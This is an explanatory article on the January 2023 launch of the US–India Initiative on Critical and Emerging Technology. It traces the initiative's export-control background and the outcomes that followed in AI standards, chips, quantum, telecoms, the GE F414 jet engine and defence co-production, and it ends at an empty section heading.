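# The January 2023 launch of the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)

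## Why was iCET launched, and what happened in Washington on 30 and 31 January 2023?

Under the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), the two governments worked together on artificial intelligence, quantum computing, semiconductors, telecoms, space and defence. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in May 2022. Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, held its first meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. In February 2025, Modi and President Donald Trump replaced it with an initiative called TRUST.

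A national security adviser coordinates security policy across ministries for a head of government. The adviser is an odd choice to run a technology programme, and the choice makes sense only in light of about fifty years of argument over what the United States would let India buy.

### From the 1974 test to the Tokyo announcement

India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, and a few years later halted its own nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). Export controls, which require a government licence to send sensitive goods, software or know-how abroad, soon reached well beyond reactors. After India tested again in 1998, Washington restricted sales of supercomputers, which are used to forecast the weather but can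 also help to design weapons. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) traces India's 2015 supercomputer programme partly to those restrictions.

President George W. Bush changed course in July 2005, when he promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India. A 2006 law let him waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act, and the two governments concluded their agreement in 2008. But in January 2025 Sullivan (2025), in *A New Frontier for the U.S.-India Partnership*, conceded that the two countries had "yet to fully realize it", and that American regulations still hindered cooperation between US companies and India's leading nuclear bodies.

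The Defence Technology and Trade Initiative (DTTI) of 2012 was a similar attempt for weapons, in which the two defence ministries would develop equipment together instead of one selling it to the other. It began with four modest "pathfinder" projects, including a hand-launched drone and protective clothing against chemical agents. None reached the prototype stage, according to The Wire's *Another India-US Defence Agreement, Same Old Obstacles*. A working group on jet engines, set up in 2015, had stopped by 2019. In *US-India co-development flop show forces new approach to DTTI*, Shukla (2019) reported that Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's procurement chief, attributed this to US export controls and to the two sides' failure to agree on what exportable technology would be useful to India. Indian engineers wanted help with the hottest parts of their own engine, while the Americans hoped to build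 American engines in India. Rajeev (2026), in *India-US Defence Partnership*, adds that several other projects clashed with equipment India was already developing for itself.

Biden and Modi announced iCET in Tokyo on 24 May 2022. India's Prime Minister's Office (2022) listed its fields as AI, quantum computing, 5G and 6G, biotechnology, space and semiconductors, and both governments put their national security councils in charge. Neither government listed arms production under iCET that day. By January 2023 iCET included it, and the White House described the Tokyo announcement as covering "defense industrial cooperation" too.

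In the eight months in between, Carnegie India, a think tank in Delhi, ran unofficial consultations with officials, executives, investors and academics. A week before the launch, Chaudhuri, Bhandari and Singh (2023) noted in *The U.S.-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* that neither government had yet made its priorities public. They advised picking four or five areas and holding one meeting a year between the advisers and another between their deputies. Officials spoke in public at least once. The programme of the Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) includes a conversation with Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security.

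### The roundtable of 30 January

The US-India Business Council (USIBC), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, hosted an industry roundtable the day before the formal meeting. Sullivan, Doval and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, met more than 40 chief executives, university presidents and "thought leaders" there, according to a White House fact sheet published the next day. VOA's *US, India Partnership Targets Arms, AI to Compete with China* (2023), a Reuters report, lists the arms maker Lockheed Martin, the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials as participants. The head of the memory-chip maker Micron and the head of the USIBC's board, a Nasdaq executive, also gave statements.

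Raimondo spoke about the two countries' role in shaping advanced technology. One session covered chips, and others covered defence and space. Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, described the energy in the room as "hypnotizing but real" and wrote that officials particularly noted the regulatory bottlenecks. He is a sympathetic observer, since he directed the think tank that had run the consultations.

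Sullivan spoke mainly about those bottlenecks. He told the executives that the two governments wanted to draw up a list of "firsts", meaning "firsts in removing barriers—on both sides", so that companies could be more ambitious. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) recorded no examples, but his meaning is fairly clear from an interview with reporters in News India Times' *U.S. and India launch high-level defense and tech initiative* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post article. He said the United States needed to adjust its rules on releasing and transferring technology, and India its regulation, tax and customs. A second official said more bluntly that American firms wanted Delhi to give them confidence that India would be a reliable buyer with the money to pay, and to make its process more transparent. A "first" was therefore a permission that one government had never given before. The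 closest thing to one under consideration that week was General Electric's application to make jet engines in India.

Doval and India's ambassador in Washington, Taranjit Singh Sandhu, asked the US to ease export controls so that India could get access to technology and the two countries could develop and produce things together. Doval also wanted to turn intentions into specific deliverables with dates, according to unnamed sources in ThePrint's *NSA Doval highlights need to convert intentions, ideas into actions*. The companies asked for easier movement of skilled workers and protection of intellectual property.

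The United States had already relaxed its export controls considerably before India made this request. In 2018 it gave India Strategic Trade Authority-1 status, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as licence-free access to advanced "dual-use" technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Much of the remaining difficulty came from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on defence goods. These also cover a lot of space technology, because a launch vehicle can serve as a ballistic missile.

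Bhandari (2023), in *Forging a High-Technology Partnership Between the United States and India*, set out how the arms rules bite in practice:

- Officials are supposed to decide on a licence within sixty days, but they can take longer on national-security grounds, and up to ninety days more where Congress must have notice.
- They can return an application without approving or denying it. Those returns do not count as denials, so the approval rate looks better than it is.
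- An Indian company with an American office has to wall off controlled information from its own Indian staff, because even theoretical access counts as a breach.
- Some Indian start-ups look at the delay and the legal bills and never apply.

American companies also lose by this. India eliminated Lockheed Martin and Boeing from a large fighter competition in 2011 partly because each order of spare parts would have needed its own clearance. Both the Indians and the Americans in the room therefore had an interest in India's request, which is presumably why Sullivan chose an audience of executives for his promise about barriers.

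### The meeting of 31 January

The formal meeting took place at the White House. The table shows the two delegations as the White House listed them. Officials in the same row are only approximate counterparts.

| Field | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | National security adviser | National security adviser |
| Space | Head of NASA; executive secretary of the National Space Council | Chairman of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) |
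| Research | Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Principal scientific adviser to the government |
| Defence | Senior Defense Department officials | Scientific adviser to the defence minister; director general of the Defence Research and Development Organisation |
| Telecoms, electronics, trade | Senior Commerce Department officials | Secretary of the Department of Telecommunications; senior officials from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
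| Diplomacy | Senior State Department officials | Ambassador to the United States |
| Coordination | National Security Council staff | National Security Council Secretariat staff |

iCET is clearly broader than the DTTI, which was chaired by the two countries' defence procurement officials. ThePrint's *India, US launch iCET, elevate strategic partnership*, a Press Trust of India (PTI) report, quotes a senior American official who explained the reasoning to Indian reporters afterwards. The official said that having the two leaders instruct their security advisers directly "helps to energise our respective bureaucracies" and shows them that they have to clear away old obstacles. That diagnosis is sensible, since an export-control problem could previously end a project that both defence ministries wanted.

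The seniority of the people listed is less encouraging on that point. The agency heads who came lead organizations that fly spacecraft or that fund or carry out research. The State and Commerce Departments, which license American exports, sent unnamed "senior officials", although Raimondo herself had attended the roundtable a day earlier. On the Indian side, the White House listed nobody from the finance or commerce ministries, although tax and customs were among the barriers that Sullivan wanted India to lower. The lists may be incomplete, but they suit a meeting to start joint projects better than one to change rules.

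The governments signed one document that day, an "implementation arrangement" in which the NSF, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, and India's Department of Science and Technology agreed on a simpler way to select and fund joint projects. It built on existing cooperation. The NSF said it had spent more than $146 million on joint work with Indian researchers over the previous five years. The White House's *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Modi of India* (2022) included an American plan for at least 25 joint projects with India's Technology Innovation Hubs that year, and the NSF announced 35 in August. The readout, from the leaders' meeting in Tokyo, also included a commitment to deepen the two agencies' cooperation through iCET, which the new arrangement fulfilled.

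Accounts differ on who signed for India. PTI named the principal scientific adviser. According to the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Visit of National Security Advisor to Washington DC* (2023), Ambassador Sandhu signed with the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan. The NSF also places Sandhu at the ceremony and quotes him on it. Both institutions took part in the event and their accounts agree, so Sandhu very probably signed. The scientific adviser was in the delegation, so PTI could easily have confused the two.

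### Two official accounts of one meeting

The White House published its fact sheet on the evening of 31 January. It listed about twenty items under six headings, well over the four or five areas that Carnegie India had recommended. The Indian ministry's statement followed on 1 February. The two accounts of the meeting mostly agree, but each government stressed what it had wanted from the talks.

The American and Indian texts differ most clearly on export controls. Both provide for a "standing mechanism" to deal with obstacles, which the American text describes as "regulatory barriers and business and talent mobility", while the Indian text names export controls. The White House mentioned exports to India only once, in a commitment to work with Congress to lower barriers to sales of high-performance computing technology and source code. India's Ministry of External Affairs described this more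 broadly, as an American promise to help lower export barriers in "a few critical areas", partly by seeking "legislative changes".

The ministry seems to have generalised from one item, since the White House mentioned Congress only in connection with supercomputers, although the Americans may have said more in the meetings than they put on paper. Neither wording commits anyone to a result, because an administration can ask Congress to pass a law but cannot guarantee that it will. Doval seems to have understood that the decision lay with Congress, as he also met "key Senators" during the visit.

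Both governments announced a public-private dialogue on telecoms and support for Open RAN, a mobile network design in which parts from different suppliers work together. The Indian ministry added that this would be done "using trusted sources", the usual polite way of excluding Chinese equipment without naming it. Rajan Mittal of Bharti Enterprises, an Indian telecoms group, had used the phrase about the same subject in his comments on the roundtable.

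The White House opened its statement by saying that democratic values and human rights should shape technology. The Indian ministry wrote of "trusted technology partners" and did not mention those values. It also left out the planned task force of American and Indian universities. Nor did it mention artificial intelligence, although the White House had promised joint work on standards for trustworthy AI. To a reader in Delhi on 1 February, iCET was about chips, engines, space, quantum research and telecoms, with export licences involved in all of them.

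The White House said the second meeting would be held in New Delhi "later in 2023". The Indian ministry asked for "definitive timelines" but gave none. The deputies met in Delhi for a review on 4 December 2023, according to the White House's *Readout of Principal Deputy National Security Advisor Jon Finer's Travel to India* (2023). Sullivan and Doval did not hold the second full meeting until 17 June 2024, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024).

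### China, Russia and industrial policy

Neither text mentions China or Russia. According to Hindustan Times' *India and US unveil road map for defence tech ties* (2023), the passage on democratic values was widely taken as a clear reference to fears in both countries that China would gain an edge in these technologies.

Sullivan told reporters that competition with China had been a feature of the US–India relationship for more than a decade and had become more acute in the past few years. He said China's economic practices, military moves and efforts to control supply chains had had "a profound impact on the thinking in Delhi". He described iCET, Japan's plan for a much larger defence budget and Australia's purchase of nuclear-powered submarines as parts of one strategy for the region's democracies. Dawn's *US-India partnership targets arms and AI to compete with China*, a longer version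 of the Reuters report, quotes him calling the initiative "a strategic bet by the two leaders".

The direct testimony that China drove the launch comes from Americans, and Sullivan's remark about Delhi is one government's reading of another. That reading is plausible, given the violent clashes on the India–China border, but in the published accounts of the roundtable, Doval and Sandhu spoke of "growing strategic convergence" and then of export controls. India avoids alliances, and an official text that named China would have looked rather like one. The Americans lost little by leaving China out, since Sullivan could make the point himself on the same day.

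Russia was the more awkward subject. India had long bought most of its major weapons from Moscow, and Washington hoped joint production would help it stop. India was also taking part in military exercises with Russia and buying more Russian oil during the war in Ukraine. Reuters reported that the administration was staying quiet about this and nudging India instead. A fact sheet that criticised Russia would have put Doval in a difficult position at the launch.

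Sullivan told reporters that the China and Russia factors were real, but that a big part of the story was "a bet on high tech and an industrial innovation policy", which he called the core of Biden's approach to his presidency. Biden was then subsidising chip factories in the United States, and Modi had subsidies to attract manufacturers to India. The American plan was for India to expand in older types of chip while its engineers kept coming to the United States to study and work.

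The two motives are hard to separate. In January 2025, Sullivan described the subsidy programmes on both sides as a response to industries that had become "overly reliant on China". Chhabra, who had left the White House by that April, ranked the motives more firmly that month. He granted in ThePrint's *Tarun Chabra, former US coordinator for Technology backs India-US alignment* that the cooperation had benefited both countries, "but the key driver is the strategic context."

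## What did the fact sheet promise on AI, computing, chips, telecoms and universities, and what followed?

The White House fact sheet has six headings and eighteen main items, or twenty with the two sub-points on chips. One item records a signature, and most of the others begin with verbs that make the commitment easy to meet.

| Heading | Main items | Opening verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation ecosystems | 4 | signing, establishing, drawing, promoting |
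| Defence | 4 | developing, noting, enhancing, launching |
| Semiconductors | 1 | enhancing |
| Space | 6 | strengthening (twice), identifying, initiating, welcoming, expanding |
| Science and engineering talent | 1 | noting |
| Telecommunications | 2 | launching, advancing |

No item in the fact sheet includes a sum of money, and only the space items have dates. AI and quantum technology come under "innovation ecosystems", next to supercomputers and research grants. They have no heading of their own, although Modi's office had put them first in its list of fields in May 2022.

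### Standards for trustworthy AI

AI appears in two items, one of which is the research arrangement with the NSF, where it is one of several fields. In the other, the White House said the two governments would pursue "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI" by coordinating on "consensus, multi-stakeholder standards" in line with democratic values.

A standard here is a published specification, for example of how a company should document the data behind a model. A benchmark is a scored test that lets a buyer or regulator compare two systems. "Consensus" refers to how standards committees usually work, redrafting until no important participant still objects. "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments. The item also includes the phrase "drawing from global efforts", so the plan was probably to agree on positions to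 take in existing international committees rather than write a separate US–India rulebook.

That could have been useful, because a company would have to pass a test only once if American and Indian regulators both accepted it, and two large countries that argue for the same text have some weight in a committee. But the item does not name a body on either side to do the work, such as the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specify what would be tested, or set a deadline. Without these details, it is hard to see how either government could have broken the promise, or how an outsider could tell whether they had kept it.

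No joint AI standard or benchmark seems to have followed. When Modi visited Washington in June 2023, he and Biden promised to collaborate on "trustworthy and responsible AI", including generative AI, and to reduce discrimination and bias, according to Daily Excelsior's *India, US to enhance tech commerce*. At the second full iCET meeting a year later, Doval cited a working quantum body and a telecoms dialogue, but on AI he mentioned only "important exchanges", according to IMPRI's *Quantum Leap*. The joint fact sheet from that meeting, the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024), includes research awards in machine learning and a prize competition for AI and quantum projects, but nothing on standards.

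By Sullivan's last visit to Delhi in January 2025, the two governments' AI priorities had changed. The White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025) describes a planned framework for investing in each other's AI industries and for "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology". It also mentions military and intelligence uses of AI. Safe and trustworthy AI is still mentioned, but only in the last clause of one item.

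The Trump administration moved further in the same direction under TRUST, whose main AI project is a roadmap for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser says the roadmap is meant to identify obstacles in financing, power, connectivity and regulatory approval. The office expected milestones by the end of 2025 but does not record whether the governments met them.

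In February 2026 the two governments agreed on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", with wording very different from the 2023 language about bias. They called for an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" and for regulation that lets companies test and deploy quickly, according to the text reproduced in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement India and the US emerging as key strategic partners*. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that they also rejected what they called the "paralysis of fear".

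Washington announced its own standards project at an AI summit in Delhi that month. NIST would help develop secure and interoperable standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the project alongside new financing for countries that buy American AI.

In September 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two countries were trying to build an "AI stack" together, meaning everything from chips and data centres to applications, but that "the frontier models are clearly American models", as INDIA New England News' *US Calls India an 'Extraordinary Opportunity' for AI Cooperation* (2026) reported. In November, India joined nine other countries in a declaration on critical minerals, chip design and energy networks for AI, according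 to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

Sharma's *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure* still treats aligning standards as work for the next phase. Infrastructure probably moved ahead of standards because American companies can sell it and India is short of it, while a standards committee can work for years before either government has anything to announce.

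### Research money, universities and quantum technology

The two governments signed the NSF arrangement at the launch without setting a budget for it. It covers computer science, geosciences, mathematics, the physical sciences, engineering and emerging technologies.

The first awards came by June 2024, and the White House put them at nearly $5 million. They funded work on next-generation telecoms, connected and autonomous vehicles, and machine learning. The NSF had previously spent an average of about $29 million a year on joint work with Indian researchers, so the first awards equalled about two months of that spending. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the older figure covers every kind of collaboration and the $5 million was only a first tranche, but the White House's January 2025 list of achievements does not include a second tranche. By then, the NSF and India's Department of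 Biotechnology had also opened their first joint funding programme.

The universities' task force was a private effort that the White House only "noted". The Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, had formed it with Indian institutions, including the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), to recommend research partnerships. Its most likely result is the US–India Global Challenges Institute, a programme to link universities in the two countries. In June 2024 the White House announced more than $90 million from the two governments over five years for the institute's research on chips, farming, clean energy and health, far more than the NSF awards. But the institute, too, is missing from the January 2025 list, so it is unclear how much of the money the governments paid out.

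The quantum technology item was more concrete than the AI item because it provided for a new body, a Quantum Coordination Mechanism in which officials, companies and academics would arrange joint research. The two governments had set it up by June 2023, according to the White House's *Republic of India Official State Visit to the United States* (2023). Its aim was to work towards a comprehensive agreement on quantum science.

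Some modest links followed. By September 2023 a research centre in Kolkata had joined the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an American industry group, and IIT Bombay had joined the Chicago Quantum Exchange, according to LatestLY's *US Reiterates Commitment to Work with India in Quantum Domain*. The University of California, Los Angeles hosted a workshop that month on quantum hardware and on encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Indian experts also visited American national laboratories.

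The mechanism met for the second time in August 2024. According to the White House, both countries then "committed to achieving concrete outcomes", which suggests that there had been few in the nineteen months since the launch. The White House did not report a comprehensive agreement. In June 2026 an Indian foreign ministry official still listed quantum technology among the fields in which the two countries were "moving from principles to projects", according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026).

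### Supercomputers and AI chips

The Biden administration needed Congress's help to ease supercomputer exports to India because of section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for 1998, which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* still reprints. The law dates from November 1997, shortly before India's second round of nuclear tests.

Section 1211 applies to countries on the "Computer Tier 3" list, which includes India. An American company that wants to sell a powerful computer to one of them must notify the Commerce Department, which passes the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and, originally, to the arms control agency. If any of these bodies objects in writing within ten days, the company needs a licence. The original threshold was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. The president can raise it after reporting to Congress. Without increases,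 the law would now cover ordinary laptops.

The president can also take countries off the list, but the law forbids removing any country that has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and is named in Annex 2 of the nuclear test-ban treaty, which lists the 44 states that must ratify that treaty before it takes effect. India meets both conditions, so the president could not have removed it without a new law.

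In September 2023, as Biden arrived in Delhi for a summit, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Andy Barr, a Republican, proposed an exception for any country that the United States recognises as a "Major Defense Partner", a status India has held since 2016. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Technology Exports to India Act* (2023) cites iCET and states that the Commerce Department had issued "only a few licenses" for such computers to India. The House sent the bill to the Foreign Affairs Committee the day it was introduced and took no further action, according to Congress Docket's *Technology Exports to India Act* (2023). The bill lapsed with that Congress in January 2025. The law still contains the bar on removing India, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

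In June 2024 the White House was still working with Congress on supercomputer exports. It reported one smaller result, that India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a state research body, had joined an American-led group through which computing centres exchange information. The January 2025 list does not mention supercomputer exports.

By January 2025 the more important question was access to AI chips. That month, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The rule came within weeks of a fact sheet about "aligning protections" with Delhi, but it put India outside the top tier of close allies and would have limited how many advanced chips the country could import. The Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect. *Ship GPUs to India*, a page from the freight company TecEx, which had been urging customers to ship before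 the 15 May deadline, predicted a replacement based on agreements between governments.

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the whole "American AI stack", including chips and servers, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. India therefore gained more from the change of policy on AI chips than from anything Congress did about supercomputers, though an executive order is much easier to reverse than a law.

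### The standing mechanism

In March 2023, Raimondo and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, announced the Strategic Trade Dialogue, the closest counterpart to the standing mechanism that the two governments had promised. It first met in Washington on 6 June. The US Commerce Department, one of the agencies that issue American export licences, runs it with the Indian foreign ministry.

In an October 2024 assessment, Chaudhuri and colleagues call the dialogue one of the most consequential results of iCET. Most of its visible work was teaching. American licensing officials held a workshop for around fifty Indian companies in Bengaluru in April 2023, and more than a hundred companies and officials attended further sessions that December. Some Indian entrepreneurs then obtained licences in three or four months, instead of the usual year or more. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not say how many,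 and they took part in the process, so their account is encouraging but a weak measure of the change.

Their figures do suggest that ignorance and paperwork were a large part of the problem:

- Less than 0.5 percent of American exports to India need a licence under the Commerce Department's rules.
- The department refuses only about 1 percent of the applications it receives from all countries.
- India used its licence-free status for about $7.7 million of goods in 2022, while other countries used the same exemption for $1.3 billion.

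The refusal rate excludes companies that gave up before applying. The dialogue also did not produce the blanket exemption from American arms rules that Indian business most wanted. US officials ruled that out early in 2023, but in May 2024 they announced one for Britain and Australia as part of the three countries' submarine pact.

Progress on the movement of people is harder to credit to iCET. In January 2025 the White House cited a modernised process for H-1B visas, which skilled workers use, and clearer rules for other categories, but these were general changes to American immigration rules that also helped Indians. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio's India visit* (2026) reported in October that an American team would probably travel to Delhi to "revive" technology ties, which suggests that the channel between the two security councils had become inactive.

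### Chips

The fact sheet had one item on chips, which was its longest. The two countries promised to encourage joint ventures in India on packaging and on mature nodes, the older manufacturing processes used to make chips for cars, appliances and much military equipment. In packaging, a factory cuts up the finished silicon wafer, encloses each chip and connects it so that it can go into a device. Packaging and mature nodes would not let India make the most advanced AI chips, but they are more realistic places for a newcomer to start.

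The American and Indian chip industry associations were to write a "readiness assessment" of what India could do soon and what would take longer. They finished it by June 2024. That September the US State Department announced a chip partnership with India, under a fund for secure supply chains, that would begin with a comprehensive assessment of India's chip industry. Chaudhuri and colleagues ask, reasonably, why India needed two assessments. The department does the same in other countries, but iCET was supposed to bypass this sort of procedure.

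The largest American investment in the field came from Micron, which announced an assembly and test plant in Gujarat in June 2023 and began building it that September. Micron pays up to $825 million of the plant's $2.75 billion cost, and the Indian government and the state of Gujarat cover the rest, about 70 percent. The two leaders' joint statement predicted up to 5,000 direct jobs, so the public contribution is roughly $385,000 per job. For this reason, some economists regard India's chip subsidies as prestige spending. Defenders reply that the subsidies are meant to make the supply chain less exposed to China, a benefit that job counts don't measure.

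India extended its subsidies to assembly plants as well as fabrication plants, and agreed on Micron's tax treatment in less than six months, when comparable agreements take up to six years. Micron had reason to hurry because China's regulator had declared in May 2023 that its products posed a security risk. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that the investment was not a direct result of iCET, but think the initiative helped create a favourable mood for it.

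Other American companies made smaller commitments. Applied Materials promised $400 million for an engineering centre and opened the first part of it in March 2024. Lam Research, which also makes chip-manufacturing equipment, offered to train 60,000 Indian engineers in virtual chip-making. It expected to train about 2,800 in 2024. At that rate the programme would take more than twenty years, though Lam planned to expand it. India's Tata group chose a Taiwanese partner for its big fabrication plant. In June 2026, more than three years after the iCET launch, the top official at India's electronics ministry said that fabrication in India was "now becoming a reality", according to IANS.

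### Telecoms

The governments acted on both telecoms items. They launched the promised public-private dialogue, set up a research task force for 5G and 6G, and had finalised an "acceleration roadmap" for Open RAN by June 2024.

USAID, the American aid agency, gave $5 million to the American companies Qualcomm and Mavenir to test their Open RAN equipment in India with the mobile operator Bharti Airtel, and Qualcomm added $9.4 million of its own. Another USAID programme put $410,000 into training Indian technicians. These sums can pay for trials, but a national network costs billions, and the White House said industry was still working towards large-scale deployment.

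The trials also had a political purpose, because an operator that can mix suppliers has less need of Huawei. But the January 2025 list has no section on telecoms, and the Trump administration closed USAID later that year. According to Free Press Journal's *US, India Join Forces To Strengthen Global Undersea Cable Security*, telecoms cooperation under TRUST had extended to undersea cable security by September 2026, partly because India's new data centres will need the connections.

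## What did it promise on defence and space, and what followed?

In the fact sheet, the White House named only one company, General Electric (GE), which had applied to make jet engines jointly in India for Indian-built aircraft. The White House promised an "expeditious review" of the application. The other defence items were a roadmap for joint production, research on maritime security and surveillance, and a programme to connect start-ups. The article in News India Times called the engine application the "one concrete step" in a launch that otherwise consisted mostly of intentions.

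### The General Electric engine

The engine is the F414, which GE designed for the US Navy's Super Hornet fighter. India wants it for the Tejas Mark 2, an enlarged version of its own light fighter, and for the first versions of a stealth aircraft, the Advanced Medium Combat Aircraft (AMCA). India designs fighters but still buys the engines for them. The turbine is the hardest part to make, because the gas inside it is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. The blades survive only because of how the manufacturer casts, coats and cools them, and an engineer cannot learn all of that by taking an engine apart.

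Business Standard's *An unfinished mission* (2026) lists five countries that have mastered engine technology: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and, since the late 2010s, China. They guard it closely. In 2022 a US court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to twenty years in prison for trying to steal engine technology from GE.

American arms rules cover drawings, process instructions and engineers' advice as well as the engine itself, so GE needed a government licence before it could show an Indian manufacturer how to make one. It applied to produce the engine in India and transfer the technology in phases. Washington promised an "expeditious review" of the application but did not commit to approving it. A refusal would have been awkward, though, because the White House had publicised the application.

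A senior official told reporters that "we really haven't done this anywhere else". This was true only in a narrow sense, because GE had already arranged for a South Korean company to assemble F414s and make some of their parts. The official probably meant the amount of know-how on offer, and perhaps the choice of customer, since India is not a US treaty ally and flies many Russian aircraft.

The next step came on 22 June 2023, during Modi's state visit to Washington, when GE Aerospace (2023) announced a memorandum of understanding with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), India's state-owned aircraft maker. A memorandum is not a contract, and GE wrote only of "potential joint production". The defence publisher Janes reported that GE was still working with the US government to get export authorisation.

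The administration also had to notify Congress, which can block such a deal. In their joint statement that September, Biden and Modi said the notification process had ended on 29 August 2023, 210 days after the iCET launch. The normal limits that Bhandari described add up to 150 days, so Washington was slower than its own timetable, but it cleared the way for the most sensitive item on the list within the year.

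GE and HAL then took much longer to agree on what technology GE would transfer. In June 2024 the White House noted "progress in negotiations". In February 2025 HAL's chairman, D. K. Sunil, said a team had just visited GE's offices in Boston to discuss an 80 percent transfer of technology, Janes (2025) reported. Janes understood that the companies had not yet agreed on which technologies HAL would get. On 14 April 2026 GE announced that the two had "reached agreement on technical matters", according to Telangana Today's *GE Aerospace and HAL near deal to co-produce F414 jet engines* (2026). The Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, said they had agreed to transfer key manufacturing expertise but had yet to sign a final contract. Sources told News Arena India to expect the contract later in 2026, but neither company seems to have announced one since.

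The American government took about seven months after the launch to do its part, and the companies then took more than two and a half years to settle the technical terms alone. The longest delay was therefore in the companies' talks rather than in export controls, the main Indian complaint at the launch. Export controls may still have lengthened those talks, since a licence can limit what a company may share, and some of the argument over technologies could have been about those limits.

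The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called a transfer of "up to 80 percent" extraordinary, but Cygnus (2026), in *Breaking the engine barrier*, pointed out that nobody had publicly confirmed the level in detail. Even if the figure is correct, the remaining fifth could include the turbine techniques that India most wants.

HAL already builds Russian fighter engines under licence, and it has not learned to design a competitive one by doing so. It would learn more modern processes by building the F414, but only once there is a contract. In August 2025, two years after the memorandum, Modi was still urging Indian scientists to take up jet engines as a challenge. *Repairing the Breach* (Curtis, Martyn and Gupta, 2026) calls the memorandum the most significant advance in defence ties under Biden, but it goes too far in making the common claim that the deal "will make India one of a handful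 of nations" able to produce jet engines.

India's separate negotiations with GE over F414s for the AMCA prototypes have not helped the talks on joint production with HAL. Rana (2026), in *Tejas Mk1A hits fresh hurdle as one GE engine fails acceptance parameters*, reported in June that GE wanted about three times the earlier price for the prototype engines.

Rana also described the trouble with the F404, the smaller GE engine in the current Tejas:

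- India ordered 99 of them in 2021 for $716 million. The first arrived in March 2025, a year after HAL was due to deliver the first aircraft.
- GE had delivered six by May 2026, and the sixth failed its acceptance inspection. HAL has claimed damages for the delays.
- India ordered another 113 in November 2025 for about $1 billion. GE has promised 24 engines in 2026–27 and 30 a year after that, so it would need about seven years to finish both orders.

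India's air force has 29 fighter squadrons and is supposed to have 42 and a half, so the delays matter a good deal and strengthen the case for making engines in India. In ORF America's *A Q&A with Dhruva Jaishankar*, the think tank's head says India worries about slow American deliveries and about foreign governments revoking licences. A factory in India would help with the first worry, but not much with the second if it still depended on American parts and permissions.

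India is looking to Europe for the engine after the F414. In August, Pasricha (2026) reported in *Rolls-Royce, Safran vie for India's next-generation fighter engine* that the two companies, one British and one French, were competing for the work.

### The roadmap, the howitzer and the armoured vehicle

The Defence Industrial Cooperation Roadmap was meant to speed up joint development and production, starting with jet engines, "munition related technologies" and "other systems". Defence ministers Lloyd Austin and Rajnath Singh concluded it in Delhi in June 2023. They chose air combat, land vehicles, surveillance, munitions and undersea systems as broad priorities.

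The DTTI had failed to achieve joint production, and most firm deals since the roadmap have been ordinary sales. India committed in autumn 2024 to buying 31 American drones, according to War on the Rocks. Curtis and colleagues list a late-2025 agreement to buy Javelin anti-tank missiles and guided artillery rounds, a nearly $1 billion contract to maintain American-made naval helicopters, and a decision to buy six more P-8I patrol aircraft. India had suspended talks on the aircraft in August 2025, when Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on Indian exports. In February 2026, India also approved $1.1 billion for Russian air-defence missiles.

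The Javelin missiles are the most likely exception. Open Magazine's *India-US defence ties* (2026), an overview from late November, describes their joint production as part of the growing partnership, which would fit the roadmap's priority on munitions.

In October 2025 Singh and the new American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, renewed a ten-year defence agreement first signed in 2005, and promised more work on defence technology. Earlier agreements had given India priority for the delivery of defence goods, as Jaishankar (2025) told Congress that December. The F404 case suggests that this priority does not help much when the manufacturer is short of engines.

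At the launch, an anonymous official told reporters about two further projects, the M777 howitzer and the Stryker armoured vehicle, which India would build for its own army and eventually for export. The White House left both out of the fact sheet, perhaps because listing them there would have been a firmer commitment than mentioning them in a briefing.

India already had the howitzer. It had ordered 145 in 2016, most for assembly by an Indian company, so more production would have been a fairly small step. The Stryker would have been new to the Indian army. By June 2024 the two governments had reached only "discussions" on "the possible co-production of land warfare systems", and named neither weapon. Trump and Modi revived the Stryker proposal in February 2025, when they announced plans to pursue joint production of it and the Javelin that year. War on the Rocks also listed the Stryker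 among projects the new administration could take up, so it was still a proposal two years after the launch.

### Surveillance research and the start-ups

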